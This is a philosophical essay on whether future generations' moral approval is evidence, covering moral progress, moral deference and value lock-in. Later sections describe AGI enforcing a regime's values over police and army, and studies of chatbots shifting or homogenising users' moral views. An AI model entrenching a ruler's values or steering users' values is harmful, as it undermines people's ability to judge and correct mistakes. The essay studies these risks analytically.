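History gives us reason to doubt our moral judgement. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing (closer to slavery or death than to insult) that is large in scale and the responsibility of many people. His "Inductive Worry" is that nearly every other society has been guilty of one. Most of them oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, exploited foreigners and tortured prisoners, and many of those who took part sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams concedes that he is no historian and that the claim about sincerity is largely his own impression. Still, he thinks it naive to suppose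 that ours is the first generation to get everything right, especially since such a generation would probably have parents who got nearly everything right.

He adds a Disjunctive Worry, which doesn't depend on history. Suppose we are 95 per cent sure of each of 15 independent claims, for example that our prisons are not a moral catastrophe and that our treatment of the world's poor is not one. The chance that all 15 are true is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent, so it is more likely than not that at least one is false.

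Neither worry shows which claim is false. If we learned that at least one of the 15 claims was false, the chance that any particular one was false would rise only from 5 to about 9 per cent. A forecast of our descendants' views could be more useful, because it would point to a particular claim. Suppose later generations reverse 60 per cent of their ancestors' mistaken judgements and 10 per cent of the correct ones. If we then learned that they would reverse our judgement about prisons, the chance that it was wrong would rise from 5 to 24 per cent.

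But the Inductive Worry doesn't supply those two rates. If nearly every society has had grave blind spots, our descendants will probably have some too, so by itself the worry is a reason to trust everyone less. To defer to our descendants, we would also need to know that they are likely to be right where they differ from us.

### Moral progress as a track record

*Why We Should Negatively Discount the Well-Being of Future Generations* (Price 2024, *Journal of Practical Ethics*) argues that later people will probably be morally better. Governments often discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Price argues that there is a reason to do the opposite, because we should give priority to more deserving people, and future people will probably deserve more than we do. Only the prediction that later people will be morally better matters for deferring to their judgement.

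Price supports it by induction. He says that, over the long run, people have extended moral concern from the tribe to more of humanity and now to other animals, abolished slavery, and set up human rights institutions. He treats the wars and genocides of recent centuries as outliers from this trend. He recognises that attitudes might be improving only by our current standards, and that nobody can prove without circularity that those standards are better than earlier ones. But he thinks they do better on one "quasi-objective metric", internal coherence. For example, Enlightenment thinkers proclaimed human equality while excluding women and other races, but most people today don't make these arbitrary exceptions.

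Coherence is a weaker sign of truth than this example suggests. Enlightenment thinkers could also have removed the contradiction by giving up equality and defending a hierarchy of races and sexes on principle. That position would have been just as coherent but much worse. We approve of how people resolved the contradiction because we already accept equality.

The trend Price describes also covers a very long period. He is thinking about actions whose effects may last for thousands of generations, and he says his argument doesn't depend on whether we are more deserving than our grandparents. The descendants on a slippery slope may live only forty years from now, so their generation could easily be one of his outliers.

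Much of the record is also the wrong kind of evidence about slippery slopes, where descendants accept something that we condemn. When people abolished slavery or judicial torture, they condemned something that earlier generations had accepted. To judge how far to trust our descendants, we should look at earlier cases in which people stopped condemning something.

Some of those cases are encouraging, since people came to accept marriage between races, homosexuality and the Black governors whom the preacher of 1845 feared. In others, moral views got worse first. Many American politicians of the founding generation called slavery an evil that they didn't know how to end, but by the 1830s some Southern leaders were defending it as a positive good. Between 1907 and the 1930s, about thirty American states passed laws allowing doctors to sterilise people against their will. Someone in 1900 who had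 correctly predicted those laws and deferred to the people who passed them would have adopted a terrible view. Later generations reversed both mistakes, but anyone who defers to the future has to choose which generation to follow, and we often can't predict beyond the next one or two.

### Judging progress under better conditions

Buchanan and Powell are more cautious in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They think moral progress happens, but they refuse to define it as movement towards the norms we now accept, because people have so often been wrong about morality and the sources of their errors remain. Their provisional list of types of progress includes better compliance with valid norms, better motives, and the removal of moral prohibitions that people should never have had. Many would count the decline of the norm against unmarried women having children as an example of the last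 type. Buchanan and Powell suggest that this decline might turn out not to be progress in an unjust society that leaves poor unmarried mothers without support.

They describe the conditions under which people judge more reliably whether a change is progress, rather than ranking generations. People do better when they have good information about a norm's consequences, when the discussion excludes no points of view, when they know how norms have changed before and what the alternatives are, and when they can correct for predictable biases. A later generation has some claim to our trust if it meets these conditions better than we do, and less if it meets them worse, regardless of when it lives.

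Buchanan and Powell emphasize inequality as a source of bias. They cite a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, from an aristocratic woman in pre-Revolutionary France to her daughter. She begins as an affectionate grandmother, then mentions that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen other people, and she calls this a fine example. These people were her neighbours, but her position kept her from seeing them as people who suffered. Inequality can also make false beliefs look true. If a society bars women from all but the most basic schooling, few will get the chance to show what they can do, and everyday experience will seem to confirm that they can do little.

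Buchanan and Powell therefore reach a conclusion much like Douglas's. They argue that people can best judge whether extending human rights is progress when they live in a society that already respects those rights sufficiently, because they can see what everyone is capable of only in such a society.

A defender of almost any practice could say the same. Members of a closed religious order, for example, may insist that only those who have lived by its rule can appreciate it. The argument about human rights is better because we can say what people learn. Anyone who doubts that women can practise medicine can look at the results of women who do and be convinced without first accepting a theory of rights.

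### Future-proof ethics

Some people have used the judgement of later generations to guide their own conduct. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that we try to make our ethics "future-proof", by which he meant making decisions that will look better in hindsight, after a great deal of moral progress, than those our habits and peers would lead us to make.

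In *"Moral Progress" vs. the Simple Passage of Time*, Karnofsky responds to readers who objected that future people's views will differ from ours just as ours differ from our ancestors', and that these differences are random changes rather than progress. He found two versions of this objection. Some readers believed in objective moral truth and cared only about that, so future opinion didn't interest them. Others thought morality so subjective that nobody could improve it. Karnofsky places himself between them. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think after learning and reflecting more, much as someone can believe that taste in art is subjective and still want to develop better taste.

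He answered that by "moral progress" he means only changes that the reader would consider progress, whether because they bring people closer to an objective truth, because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, or for any other good reason. Future-proof ethics concerns a future in which people's ethics have "improved", not merely "changed".

Like Douglas's non-corruption condition, this distinction lets us learn from later people's verdicts without having to accept a verdict produced by a drug or propaganda. But Karnofsky's test is stricter, because it requires a good reason for the change, while Douglas's condition requires only that there was no bad influence. Suppose our descendants come to accept enhancement only because of a change in fashion. They are not corrupt by Douglas's definition, but Karnofsky would not count the change as progress.

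The test may not give much guidance. If a change counts as progress only when its result looks better to me, I have to decide whether enhancement is acceptable before I can tell whether a society that accepts it has progressed, so the appeal to the future adds nothing. The preacher of 1845 could have adopted future-proof ethics without changing any of his opinions, because he would have described a society with Black governors as changed but not improved.

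The test does give independent guidance if a change counts as progress because of how it came about. Then I can ask what people would think about enhancement after they had seen its effects, heard from those it burdens and argued freely about it, and I might not like the answer. This is also how Karnofsky describes the future self whose opinion he cares about. However, his definition allows readers to judge a change either by its result or by how it came about. The examples that make the definition attractive, such as the growing acceptance of homosexuality, don't show which approach he is using, because most of his readers will approve of both the result and much of what led to it.

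### The random-walk objection

The suspicion that moral change is random can be stated precisely by modelling a society's values as a point in a space with *d* dimensions, one for each question on which values can vary, such as how harshly to punish theft or how much to care about animals. Each year the point moves by a random amount in every dimension. The steps are independent, with mean zero and variance *s*, and no step is more likely to be an improvement than a deterioration.

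Now compare a society in year *t* with our own in year *T*. In any one dimension, the difference between them is the sum of *T − t* independent steps. The variances of independent steps add up, so the expected square of that difference is *s*(*T − t*). The squared distance in the whole space is the sum of the squared differences in each dimension, which gives:

Expected squared distance = d × s × (T − t)

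With ten dimensions and a variance of 1, a society 400 years ago would typically be about 63 units from ours, and a society 100 years ago about 32. If we measure goodness by closeness to our own values, history will appear to have been improving for centuries, even though by construction it had no direction. People in 1600 would have seen the same thing when they looked back. By the same formula, a society 100 years from now would typically be about 32 units from ours, so we should expect it to look like a decline.

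The formula gives an average, so a single history could still drift back to around our present views. This is less likely with more dimensions. If the steps follow a bell curve, the squared distance typically differs from its expected value by 141 per cent in one dimension but by only 14 per cent in a hundred. Societies have views on many moral questions, so random drift would look very much like steady progress.

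Whether morality has been improving, drifting at random or getting worse, we should expect past values to be more like ours the closer they are to the present. So this pattern isn't evidence of progress. The objection doesn't show that values do drift at random, but if they did, our descendants would be as likely to approve of enhancement if it was wrong as if it was right, so their approval wouldn't be evidence either way.

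In principle, we could test for drift. Under pure drift, the typical distance between two societies' values grows with the square root of the time between them, so doubling the time multiplies the distance by about 1.4. If values move steadily in one direction, doubling the time doubles the distance. But even a steady direction need not be a good one. People may gradually adopt whatever moral opinions are pleasant to express. This tendency could have made them kinder to minorities in the past, but could later lead them to avoid unwelcome truths or neglect problems that have no appealing solution. A process that has improved our values so far might stop doing so, and if we don't understand why it worked, we can't tell when.

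### Changes with a traceable cause

The best reply to the random-walk objection is to look at why people changed their minds rather than how close their views have come to ours. Some changes came from better information. Europeans stopped executing witches partly because they came to doubt that anyone could harm a neighbour by magic. A judge in 1600 who wanted to protect the innocent would have had to agree that the executions should stop if he had known what we know, so we can call this change an improvement without assuming that our values are better than his.

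This reply applies only to factual mistakes. Evan Williams compares a person who supported genocide because he believed in a Jewish conspiracy with one who thought it was a just punishment for rejecting Jesus. He regards them as about equally guilty. Evidence could in principle show the first person that there was no conspiracy, but it is hard to say what fact would refute the second person's view of punishment.

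Moral concern has narrowed in one respect. Many societies gave weight to the wishes of dead ancestors and spirits, which most people in rich countries now ignore. If there are no spirits, dropping them from consideration was a correction. Explaining such changes as corrections of factual beliefs is better than saying that the circle of moral concern always widens, because it accounts for both widening and narrowing and implies that we should reverse course if we turned out to be wrong about the facts.

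Greater consistency is weaker evidence that later moral views are better, since people can resolve a contradiction by giving up the wrong belief. Enlightenment thinkers, for example, could have resolved the conflict between equality and slavery by rejecting equality. In practice, the people harmed by a contradiction often help others see which belief to give up. Once formerly enslaved people published their life stories and spoke in public, white Americans who believed in equality found it much harder to make an exception of them. This testimony added information that the original discussion lacked, so its effect on opinion was not random.

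An appeal to excluded voices requires a moral view about whose exclusion matters. Opponents of abortion think embryos are the excluded party, and advocates for animals say the same of pigs. The appeal works best for people who could speak for themselves if others let them.

These replies support trusting later generations selectively. Suppose later generations are right in 80 per cent of the disagreements that we can trace to better information or newly heard testimony, and in 50 per cent of the rest, and that the two kinds are equally common. Someone who always defers to them will be right 65 per cent of the time. But if we know that our descendants would accept enhancement because they had seen its results, the chance that they are right is 80 per cent, and if fashion would persuade them, it is 50 per cent. A forecast of their views is therefore a good deal more useful when it includes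 the reason they will change their minds.

### Trusting someone else's moral judgement

Many philosophers think that even if our descendants had an excellent record of moral judgement, there would still be something wrong with taking a moral view from them. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) imagines someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. She could reasonably trust a friend about whether animals suffer. But if the friend simply says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without any reasons, she seems to have failed to do something she should have done for herself. Hills calls a moral claim offered without reasons "pure moral testimony".

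Alison Hills accepts that we might gain moral knowledge from testimony, but thinks we should usually aim for moral understanding. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons when given the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones. Testimony doesn't normally pass on these abilities.

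Understanding also matters for how we act. Immanuel Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it to protect his business. Hills adds a shopkeeper who does it only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes honesty right, so she thinks his action is right but not morally worthy. She still accepts deference in some cases, because some people's judgement is so biased or poor that they would do better to follow someone else's.

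Sarah McGrath sees this unease as a puzzle for people who believe in moral facts. If some moral facts are deep and hard to see, we should expect some people to be better at finding them, and relying on those people should seem no stranger than relying on a geographer. The puzzle applies to Douglas, whose argument requires a truth about the further practice that experienced descendants might see and we might miss. One response is that nobody needs a moral expert because moral truths are accessible to everyone. Fritz reports McGrath's reply in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*. The amount of moral disagreement suggests that many serious people can't reach important moral truths unaided. And if "accessible" means only that they could reach these truths in principle, then the answer to a very long sum is accessible too, yet we are happy to rely on someone else for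 it.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that moral testimony needs a special explanation. People rely on it whenever they take moral advice. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding can't decide whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They ask a friend, because their own interest in a cheaper wedding may distort their judgement. In other cases, people ask someone more skilled at a particular kind of judgement. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading an X-ray, which people learn by looking at many examples.

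Sliwa thinks something other than deference explains why some cases seem disturbing. A man who phones a friend to ask whether to save a drowning child or his new suit is alarming because he doesn't already know the answer, but since he doesn't, he is right to ask. People may also ask for advice so that they can blame the adviser. The question about meat is controversial. If the woman who asked it had gone to another friend who was just as reliable in general, she might have heard the opposite, so neither answer settles it. Sliwa says the same about a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake.

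Descendants have some of the qualities that Sliwa looks for in an adviser. They will have had more practice in judging genetic interventions, and they won't share all our prejudices, although they may have financial interests that we lack. But her point about controversy is a problem for deferring to them when the people in each possible future would approve of the path that led to them. Choosing a path is then much like choosing which friend to ask, unless one group of descendants knows more than the others.

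Davia and Palmira draw a similar conclusion in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*. They argue that moral deference seems suspect because it is usually to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If they are right, the suspicion should weaken where our descendants are better placed to judge than we are. Whether our descendants are better placed depends on whether people can test our objection by living with the first practice.

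David Enoch goes further than Sliwa, arguing in *Moral Deference* that we are sometimes obliged to defer to a better judge because we have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of doing wrong. Fritz describes an example of Enoch's in which emotion easily sways Enoch's own judgement about wars. A colleague judges them more carefully, and Enoch has often disagreed with the colleague at first and later agreed. It would be reckless for him to ignore this record the next time they disagree.

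However, the record consists of Enoch's own changes of mind, so it would look the same if his colleague had merely worn him down. Enoch can rule this out by remembering why he changed his mind each time. We can't do this with our descendants, because we haven't heard their reasons.

The phrase "other things being equal" matters too, because the two mistakes may not be equally bad. If permitting enhancement when it is wrong would be three times as bad as forbidding it when it is permissible, we would need to be more than 75 per cent sure that it was permissible before allowing it. In the earlier model of possible corruption, a forecast of approval with a 10 per cent risk of corruption left us only 60 per cent sure, so a duty to limit the harm we risk doing would require us to keep forbidding enhancement, even though we had come to think it was probably permissible.

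### A predicted verdict without reasons

All these cases involve an adviser who can answer questions. Sliwa notes that we should think critically even about a trustworthy person's claims. If a reliable doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, we should conclude that he is drunk, tired or joking. We can quickly check by asking "What makes you think so?", and the answer also shows whether the adviser has understood the question.

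We can't ask our descendants anything, and they might be deciding a different question from ours. By the time they decide about enhancement, they may take the word to mean a cheap injection that everyone receives in infancy, like a vaccine, whereas we are worried about rich parents buying advantages for their children. Their approval could then be sound but give us almost no evidence about the practice we had in mind.

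A verdict without reasons is also hard to apply. If we learned only that our descendants will approve of enhancement, we wouldn't know whether their reasons cover height and appearance as well as memory, or whether they depend on enhancement being free. Hills says testimony doesn't supply the ability to work out such answers, and legislators need that ability because they have to write rules for cases nobody has predicted. Her concern about moral worth seems less pressing for them, since a patient protected by a wise law has little reason to mind that the legislators took their view on trust. But citizens who lose a vote are entitled to an argument they can examine, and a prediction about people who don't yet exist gives them very little to examine.

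### Degrees of deference

Much of this trouble arises only for someone who adopts the descendants' view outright. Fritz distinguishes that from two milder responses to moral disagreement. The effect of each on the gene therapy argument is quite different:

| Response | What happens to the belief that enhancement is wrong | What happens to the argument against gene therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce confidence | The opponent still holds it, but less firmly | It survives in a weaker form |
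| Suspend judgement | The opponent neither holds it nor rejects it | It loses its normative premise |
| Switch beliefs | The opponent now thinks enhancement is permissible, because descendants will think so | The opponent has to reject it |

Only the opponent who switches beliefs has adopted a moral view on someone else's authority. Fritz argues that the usual objections to moral deference therefore don't apply to the others. Hills had claimed earlier that the objections do apply, at least to people who suspend judgement. On her account, the fact that someone disagrees doesn't explain why a moral claim is true or false, so a person who gives that fact weight is not basing her beliefs on moral reasons.

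Fritz replies with a principle he calls Minimal Humility. Under this principle, if you believe a moral claim and learn that most of the people who have spent longer than you studying the arguments about it reject it, you should become slightly less confident, as long as you can do so without giving up the belief. He imagines two careful thinkers, Ephraim and Wanda, who both base their moral beliefs on moral reasons, but only Wanda follows Minimal Humility. Wanda can still explain her beliefs, apply them to new cases and act on them for the right reasons, so she keeps everything that Hills values.

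Someone who suspends judgement about whether something is wrong temporarily gives up understanding why it is wrong, since she can't understand that without believing that it is. But people also suspend judgement when they need more time to think, and nobody objects. Fritz points out that we want to understand, but also to avoid only seeming to understand, and other people's disagreement can warn us that we may only seem to.

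This helps Douglas more than he seems to have noticed. He only needs to make an opponent of gene therapy unsure whether enhancement is permissible, not persuade them that it is, because the opponent can't establish a conclusion from a premise they no longer believe. The opponent could instead use the weaker premise that enhancement might be wrong and that we shouldn't take the risk. But then the argument depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, and the opponent must also count the patients who would go without gene therapy.

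How far we should revise our view depends on the strength of the forecast. In the earlier example, someone whose confidence that enhancement was wrong fell from 90 to 69 per cent still disagrees with their descendants. A forecast alone would justify switching sides only if it were reliable, the predicted change in view had a known and respectable cause, and our own reasons on the question were weak. Few slippery slope arguments include a forecast that meets these conditions.

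### Looking for the argument

A forecast can also be useful to someone who doesn't change their opinion. If well-informed people are going to accept enhancement, there may be an argument for it that we haven't thought of, and we can look for it. Even Hills approves of using other people's views to guide our own reflection. If we find a good argument, we will understand why enhancement is permissible and won't need to rely on our descendants' judgement.

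Failing to find a good argument for a practice is also evidence about why our descendants would accept it. Suppose we think it equally likely that a good argument would persuade them and that they would merely get used to the practice. If a serious search would find the argument 60 per cent of the time when there is one, finding nothing should reduce our estimate of the chance that it exists from 50 to 29 per cent. The reduction should be much smaller if the argument would depend on experience that nobody has yet. For example, no amount of thinking in 1970 could have shown whether children conceived by IVF would be healthy.

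In such cases we have to gather the experience, which is close to what Evan Williams recommends. Because we can't tell which of our practices is the catastrophe, he wants society to discover its mistakes faster and be better able to correct them, rather than adopt its descendants' opinions in advance. He thinks this could justify sacrifices as large as those made in a war, such as accepting a lower standard of living to pay for science and education, though he admits that some of these measures might themselves be wrong. He also wants societies to save money for moral emergencies. For example, a country that decided to stop farming animals would have to retrain half a million meat workers.

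Williams criticises the politicians who wrote Prohibition into the United States Constitution when they could have given Congress the power to regulate alcohol. They required a supermajority to undo their decision, even though later legislators would know more about its effects from experience. He would prefer laws with sunset clauses, which lapse after a fixed period unless people who have lived under them choose to keep them.

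A legislature could permit gene therapy for twenty years, after which the law would expire unless legislators voted to renew it. This would make use of our descendants' experience without requiring us to guess their verdict, and the practice could not continue through inaction alone. But a sunset clause protects us only against mistakes that people can still recognise when they vote on renewal. If living with gene therapy had damaged their judgement of it, they would renew the law.

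## What value lock-in does to the evidence

Some writers on the long-term future worry that a civilisation could lose the ability to recognise its moral mistakes, or could still recognise them but lose the power to correct them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this value lock-in. *What is lock-in*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises his definition as a single ideology or value system, or a set of them, taking control of part or all of the world and persisting for an extremely long time.

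MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but may later cool and set. The result could be beautiful or deformed, or the glass could shatter. The comparison depends on claims that Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls contentious, including that society is unusually easy to shape now and that history tends to be malleable at first and rigid later.

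### How values could become permanent

No set of values has yet had this kind of hold because, as MacAskill explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), rulers die, and they can't choose the next generation's values or build institutions that reliably pursue their goals after their death. Rivals, inventions and disasters also upset their plans. He thinks new technology could remove most of these obstacles.

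MacAskill's main example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. A dominant government could train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then put it in charge of the police and the army. The government could store copies in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same aims. MacAskill says this would be like asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the United States Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court. He takes the argument from *AGI and Lock-In*, in which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that AGI could make extreme kinds of lock-in technologically feasible.

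Permanent lock-in could happen in stages. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that values can be locked in. He points out that cities and firms can last indefinitely and still change their values, and that software, which people can copy for ever, gradually stops working well. He thinks permanent control would require a power with stable values to take over the world. The only scenario he finds remotely adequate is a single AI very quickly outgrowing everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He adds that MacAskill confuses such a takeover with a different process, in which competition among many groups, with no ruler, eventually makes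 the fittest values the most common.

Hanson may be right about permanence, but value lock-in doesn't have to be permanent to be a problem for Douglas's argument. If gene therapy would lead our descendants to adopt enhancement in forty years, a regime that controlled what people believed for fifty years would be enough to make their choice unreliable as evidence.

### What approval is worth after lock-in

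Lock-in can stop people's approval of a practice from being evidence that it is right, just as a drug would if it made them approve whether the practice was right or wrong, but lock-in can last far longer. If a government designs each new generation to approve of enhancement, anyone who is 40 per cent confident that enhancement is permissible should stay at 40 per cent, even after learning that every generation for the next ten thousand years will approve of it.

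These people could sincerely believe in enhancement and know far more than we do about genetics. MacAskill expects that the population of a dictatorship with such technology would endorse its leader because somebody had designed them to, and that the regime would not need to spy on them. A forecast of sincere beliefs produced in this way would be no more useful than a forecast of behaviour.

Their approval might still be evidence about the judgment of whoever fixed their values. Suppose the last generation that was free to choose studied enhancement carefully, with an 80 per cent chance of judging it correctly, and then made its verdict permanent. If we were initially 50 per cent confident that enhancement is acceptable, that generation's approval should raise our confidence to 80 per cent. The approval of the hundredth generation after it should leave our confidence unchanged, because it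 only repeats the earlier verdict. If we fix the values ourselves, our descendants' approval only repeats our own opinion and can't support it.

Lock-in also takes away the usual ways of finding mistakes. A society that has gone wrong usually has dissidents, neighbours who chose differently, or children who ask why things are done this way. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science progresses because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works similarly, it may depend on new people whose opinions nobody has settled beforehand. Even a well-meaning democracy could lose this source of progress if parents or legislators could choose the next generation's values and chose the prevailing ones.

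Someone deciding whether to permit a first practice should count the risk of lock-in twice. Lock-in weakens any evidence that descendants' approval provides for the practice, and it makes a mistake more harmful because nobody will correct it. This isn't always a reason to refuse, since a permanent ban on gene therapy, backed by an education that taught everyone to approve of the ban, would have the same two problems.

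### A reversible permission and an irreversible one

Imagine a genetic treatment that relieves anxiety. In one country its effect wears off after ten years, and the law that permits it lapses every twenty years unless voters renew it. In another, the alteration is heritable, every child has it within a generation, and nobody knows how to undo it. Neither country knows whether the treatment also makes people care less about each other's troubles, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it does.

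Recipients feel calmer whether or not the treatment has the side effect, so suppose that in both countries there is a 90 per cent chance either way that people will approve of it after the first twenty years. Their approval at that point is not evidence about whether the treatment has the side effect, so the chance of harm is still 30 per cent.

After that, the two countries differ. Where the treatment wears off, some people have given it up and others never had it, and they can notice changes in their friends that the friends can't see. Suppose that if the harm exists, each later review has a 50 per cent chance of exposing it, and that voters then end the practice. If there is no harm, they keep renewing it. The table follows 100 countries of each kind in which people approved at first:

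| | Reversible treatment | Irreversible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that approve after the first review | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, countries where the treatment is harmful | 30 | 30 |
| Countries that still approve after four more reviews | about 72 | 100 |
| Of these, countries where the treatment is harmful | about 2 | 30 |
| Chance that the treatment is harmless, given continued approval | 97% | 70% |

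The irreversible treatment ends up with more approval, but that approval is weaker evidence. People who had the reversible treatment could have found a reason to change their minds, and the practice would have stopped if they had, so their continued approval is evidence in its favor.

Correcting a mistake requires the ability to see it and the ability to undo it, and a society can have one without the other. People who regret hunting a species to extinction understand their mistake but can't undo it. Citizens voting on a sunset clause may be able to undo a mistake but unable to see it.

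The example understates the drawbacks of reversibility. Real voters would sometimes abandon a harmless treatment, although they could bring it back later. If the heritable version is harmless, it might also be the better treatment, since it would spare people a lifetime of repeated procedures.

### Shared beliefs that nobody planned

A society might also lose its means of correction without anyone trying to control it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could happen through large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models learn opinions from people and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them. Later models learn from those users. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" for any set of beliefs that becomes dominant and persistent, a weaker condition than MacAskill's.

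They begin with a mathematical model in which one language model and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Every member of the group takes their own imprecise measurements. The users also share their opinions with the language model, which combines them and reports back. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. If λ₁ is the weight the language model gives to each user and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the language model, the group is certain to miss the truth when:

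(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, but the repeated opinions multiply, so early errors outweigh later evidence. Below the threshold, the group converges on the truth.

This result is less alarming than it sounds. "Missing the truth" here means settling on any value except the exact one, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the error. In the model, users also never talk to each other or notice the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking counteracts the loop.

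Researchers ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on contested questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who read all their opinions and sent back a summary. On all four questions, the group's opinions ended up close together near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, so the simulation shows only that this kind of feedback loop could produce such a result.

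They then looked for the loop in 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages were. If the loop exists, variety should decline faster after a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements they could study. But over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

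Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain what caused the drops. People's chatbot messages are also an indirect sign of their beliefs. Users may have settled on a narrower range of tasks.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) later tested chatbots' influence on people's values directly, but did not test the loop. In three rounds, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. In the second round, some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed set of considerations generated by the same systems. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend anything or argue for any value.

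After talking to a chatbot, participants prioritized personal interests over social ones more than the control group did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared. Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in the participants' values or advice. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict who had shifted.

One short conversation can't show what years of use would do, and chatbots set up to change people's views may have more lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with such a chatbot affected people's moral judgements for two weeks. So there is good evidence that chatbots can influence moral opinion, but only weak evidence that they are making it uniform. If our descendants did form their view of enhancement by consulting a single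 adviser, their agreement would be little stronger as evidence than the adviser's opinion alone.

### The long reflection

The obvious response to lock-in is to put off irreversible choices so that our descendants remain free to reject what we have done. MacAskill made this case in interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Like Evan Williams, he suspects that we are unknowingly making grave moral mistakes, so he thinks we should value keeping our options open and learning more about ethics.

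His ideal is a "long reflection", in which humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irrevocable, such as settling other star systems. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, counts being locked into a bad set of futures as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. According to the forum post *What is existential security*, Ord makes the long reflection the second of three phases, after humanity reaches safety and before it sets out to achieve its potential.

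EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists three estimates of how long the long reflection should take: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. MacAskill argues that even a million years would be a tiny part of a future that could last for billions, and compares it to the time a person should spend thinking before choosing a career.

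Meanwhile, people would commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as better information, more empathy and more time. MacAskill thinks AI systems could help by supplying arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but that people should make the judgements, at least at first. He says it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to "Figure out what's right and then do that", even though he is sympathetic to the idea that there are moral facts to find.

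Supporters of the long reflection want to make sure that when people eventually reach a verdict, it will deserve trust. Unlike Douglas, they don't need to predict what our descendants will approve of.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objects that leaving moral questions to our descendants helps most if thoughtful and well-meaning people end up in control, and they would avoid most disasters anyway. He expects the worst outcomes to come from futures in which something goes irreversibly wrong and such people never get control. He accepts that keeping options open has some value, but thinks its supporters have exaggerated that value.

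The objection applies on a smaller scale to the anxiety treatment. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the companies selling the reversible version gain control of the reviews after the first one and make sure that voters always renew. If voters kept approving the treatment, the chance that it is harmless would then be 90 per cent, not 97 per cent. In four-fifths of the cases where voters kept approving a harmful treatment, the reason would be that the companies controlled the reviews. So as well as planning reviews, we have to ask who is likely to run them.

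### Protecting descendants also shapes them

To keep our descendants' judgement sound, we would have to decide what damages it. We might protect dissenters, restrict propaganda and teach children to ask for evidence. But all of these measures influence what people will come to believe, and a strict religious community might say that teaching children to doubt corrupts them. MacAskill calls this problem the "lock-in paradox": we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

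Influencing how people reach a verdict is different from deciding the verdict for them. A law that protects critics of enhancement leaves people free to accept or reject enhancement, whereas a school syllabus that presents it as wicked is meant to produce one answer. We can test any safeguard by asking whether people could still reach the opposite conclusion if that conclusion were correct. This test gives no neutral answer when people disagree about how to reach a verdict, for example about whether scripture is a source of moral knowledge. A safeguard that nobody could ever repeal would itself be a small lock-in, so it seems better to make safeguards hard to repeal than permanent, even though a later majority might then abolish a good one.

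Some people would rather make our present values permanent. The preacher of 1845 would presumably have liked to make his permanent too. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill admits that failing to lock in our values could seem reckless, since a fascist regime might one day take over. But he points out that a fascist could say the same about liberal democracy.

The long reflection could also become a form of lock-in. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson argues that many small choices in the same direction add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. To prevent such changes for centuries, humanity would need something like a world government, far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People who grew up in this static world might come to think it ideal, and if a small group could veto any proposal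 to end the reflection, it might never end. We would have the usual reason to doubt the approval of people raised in that world, since they would have known nothing else.

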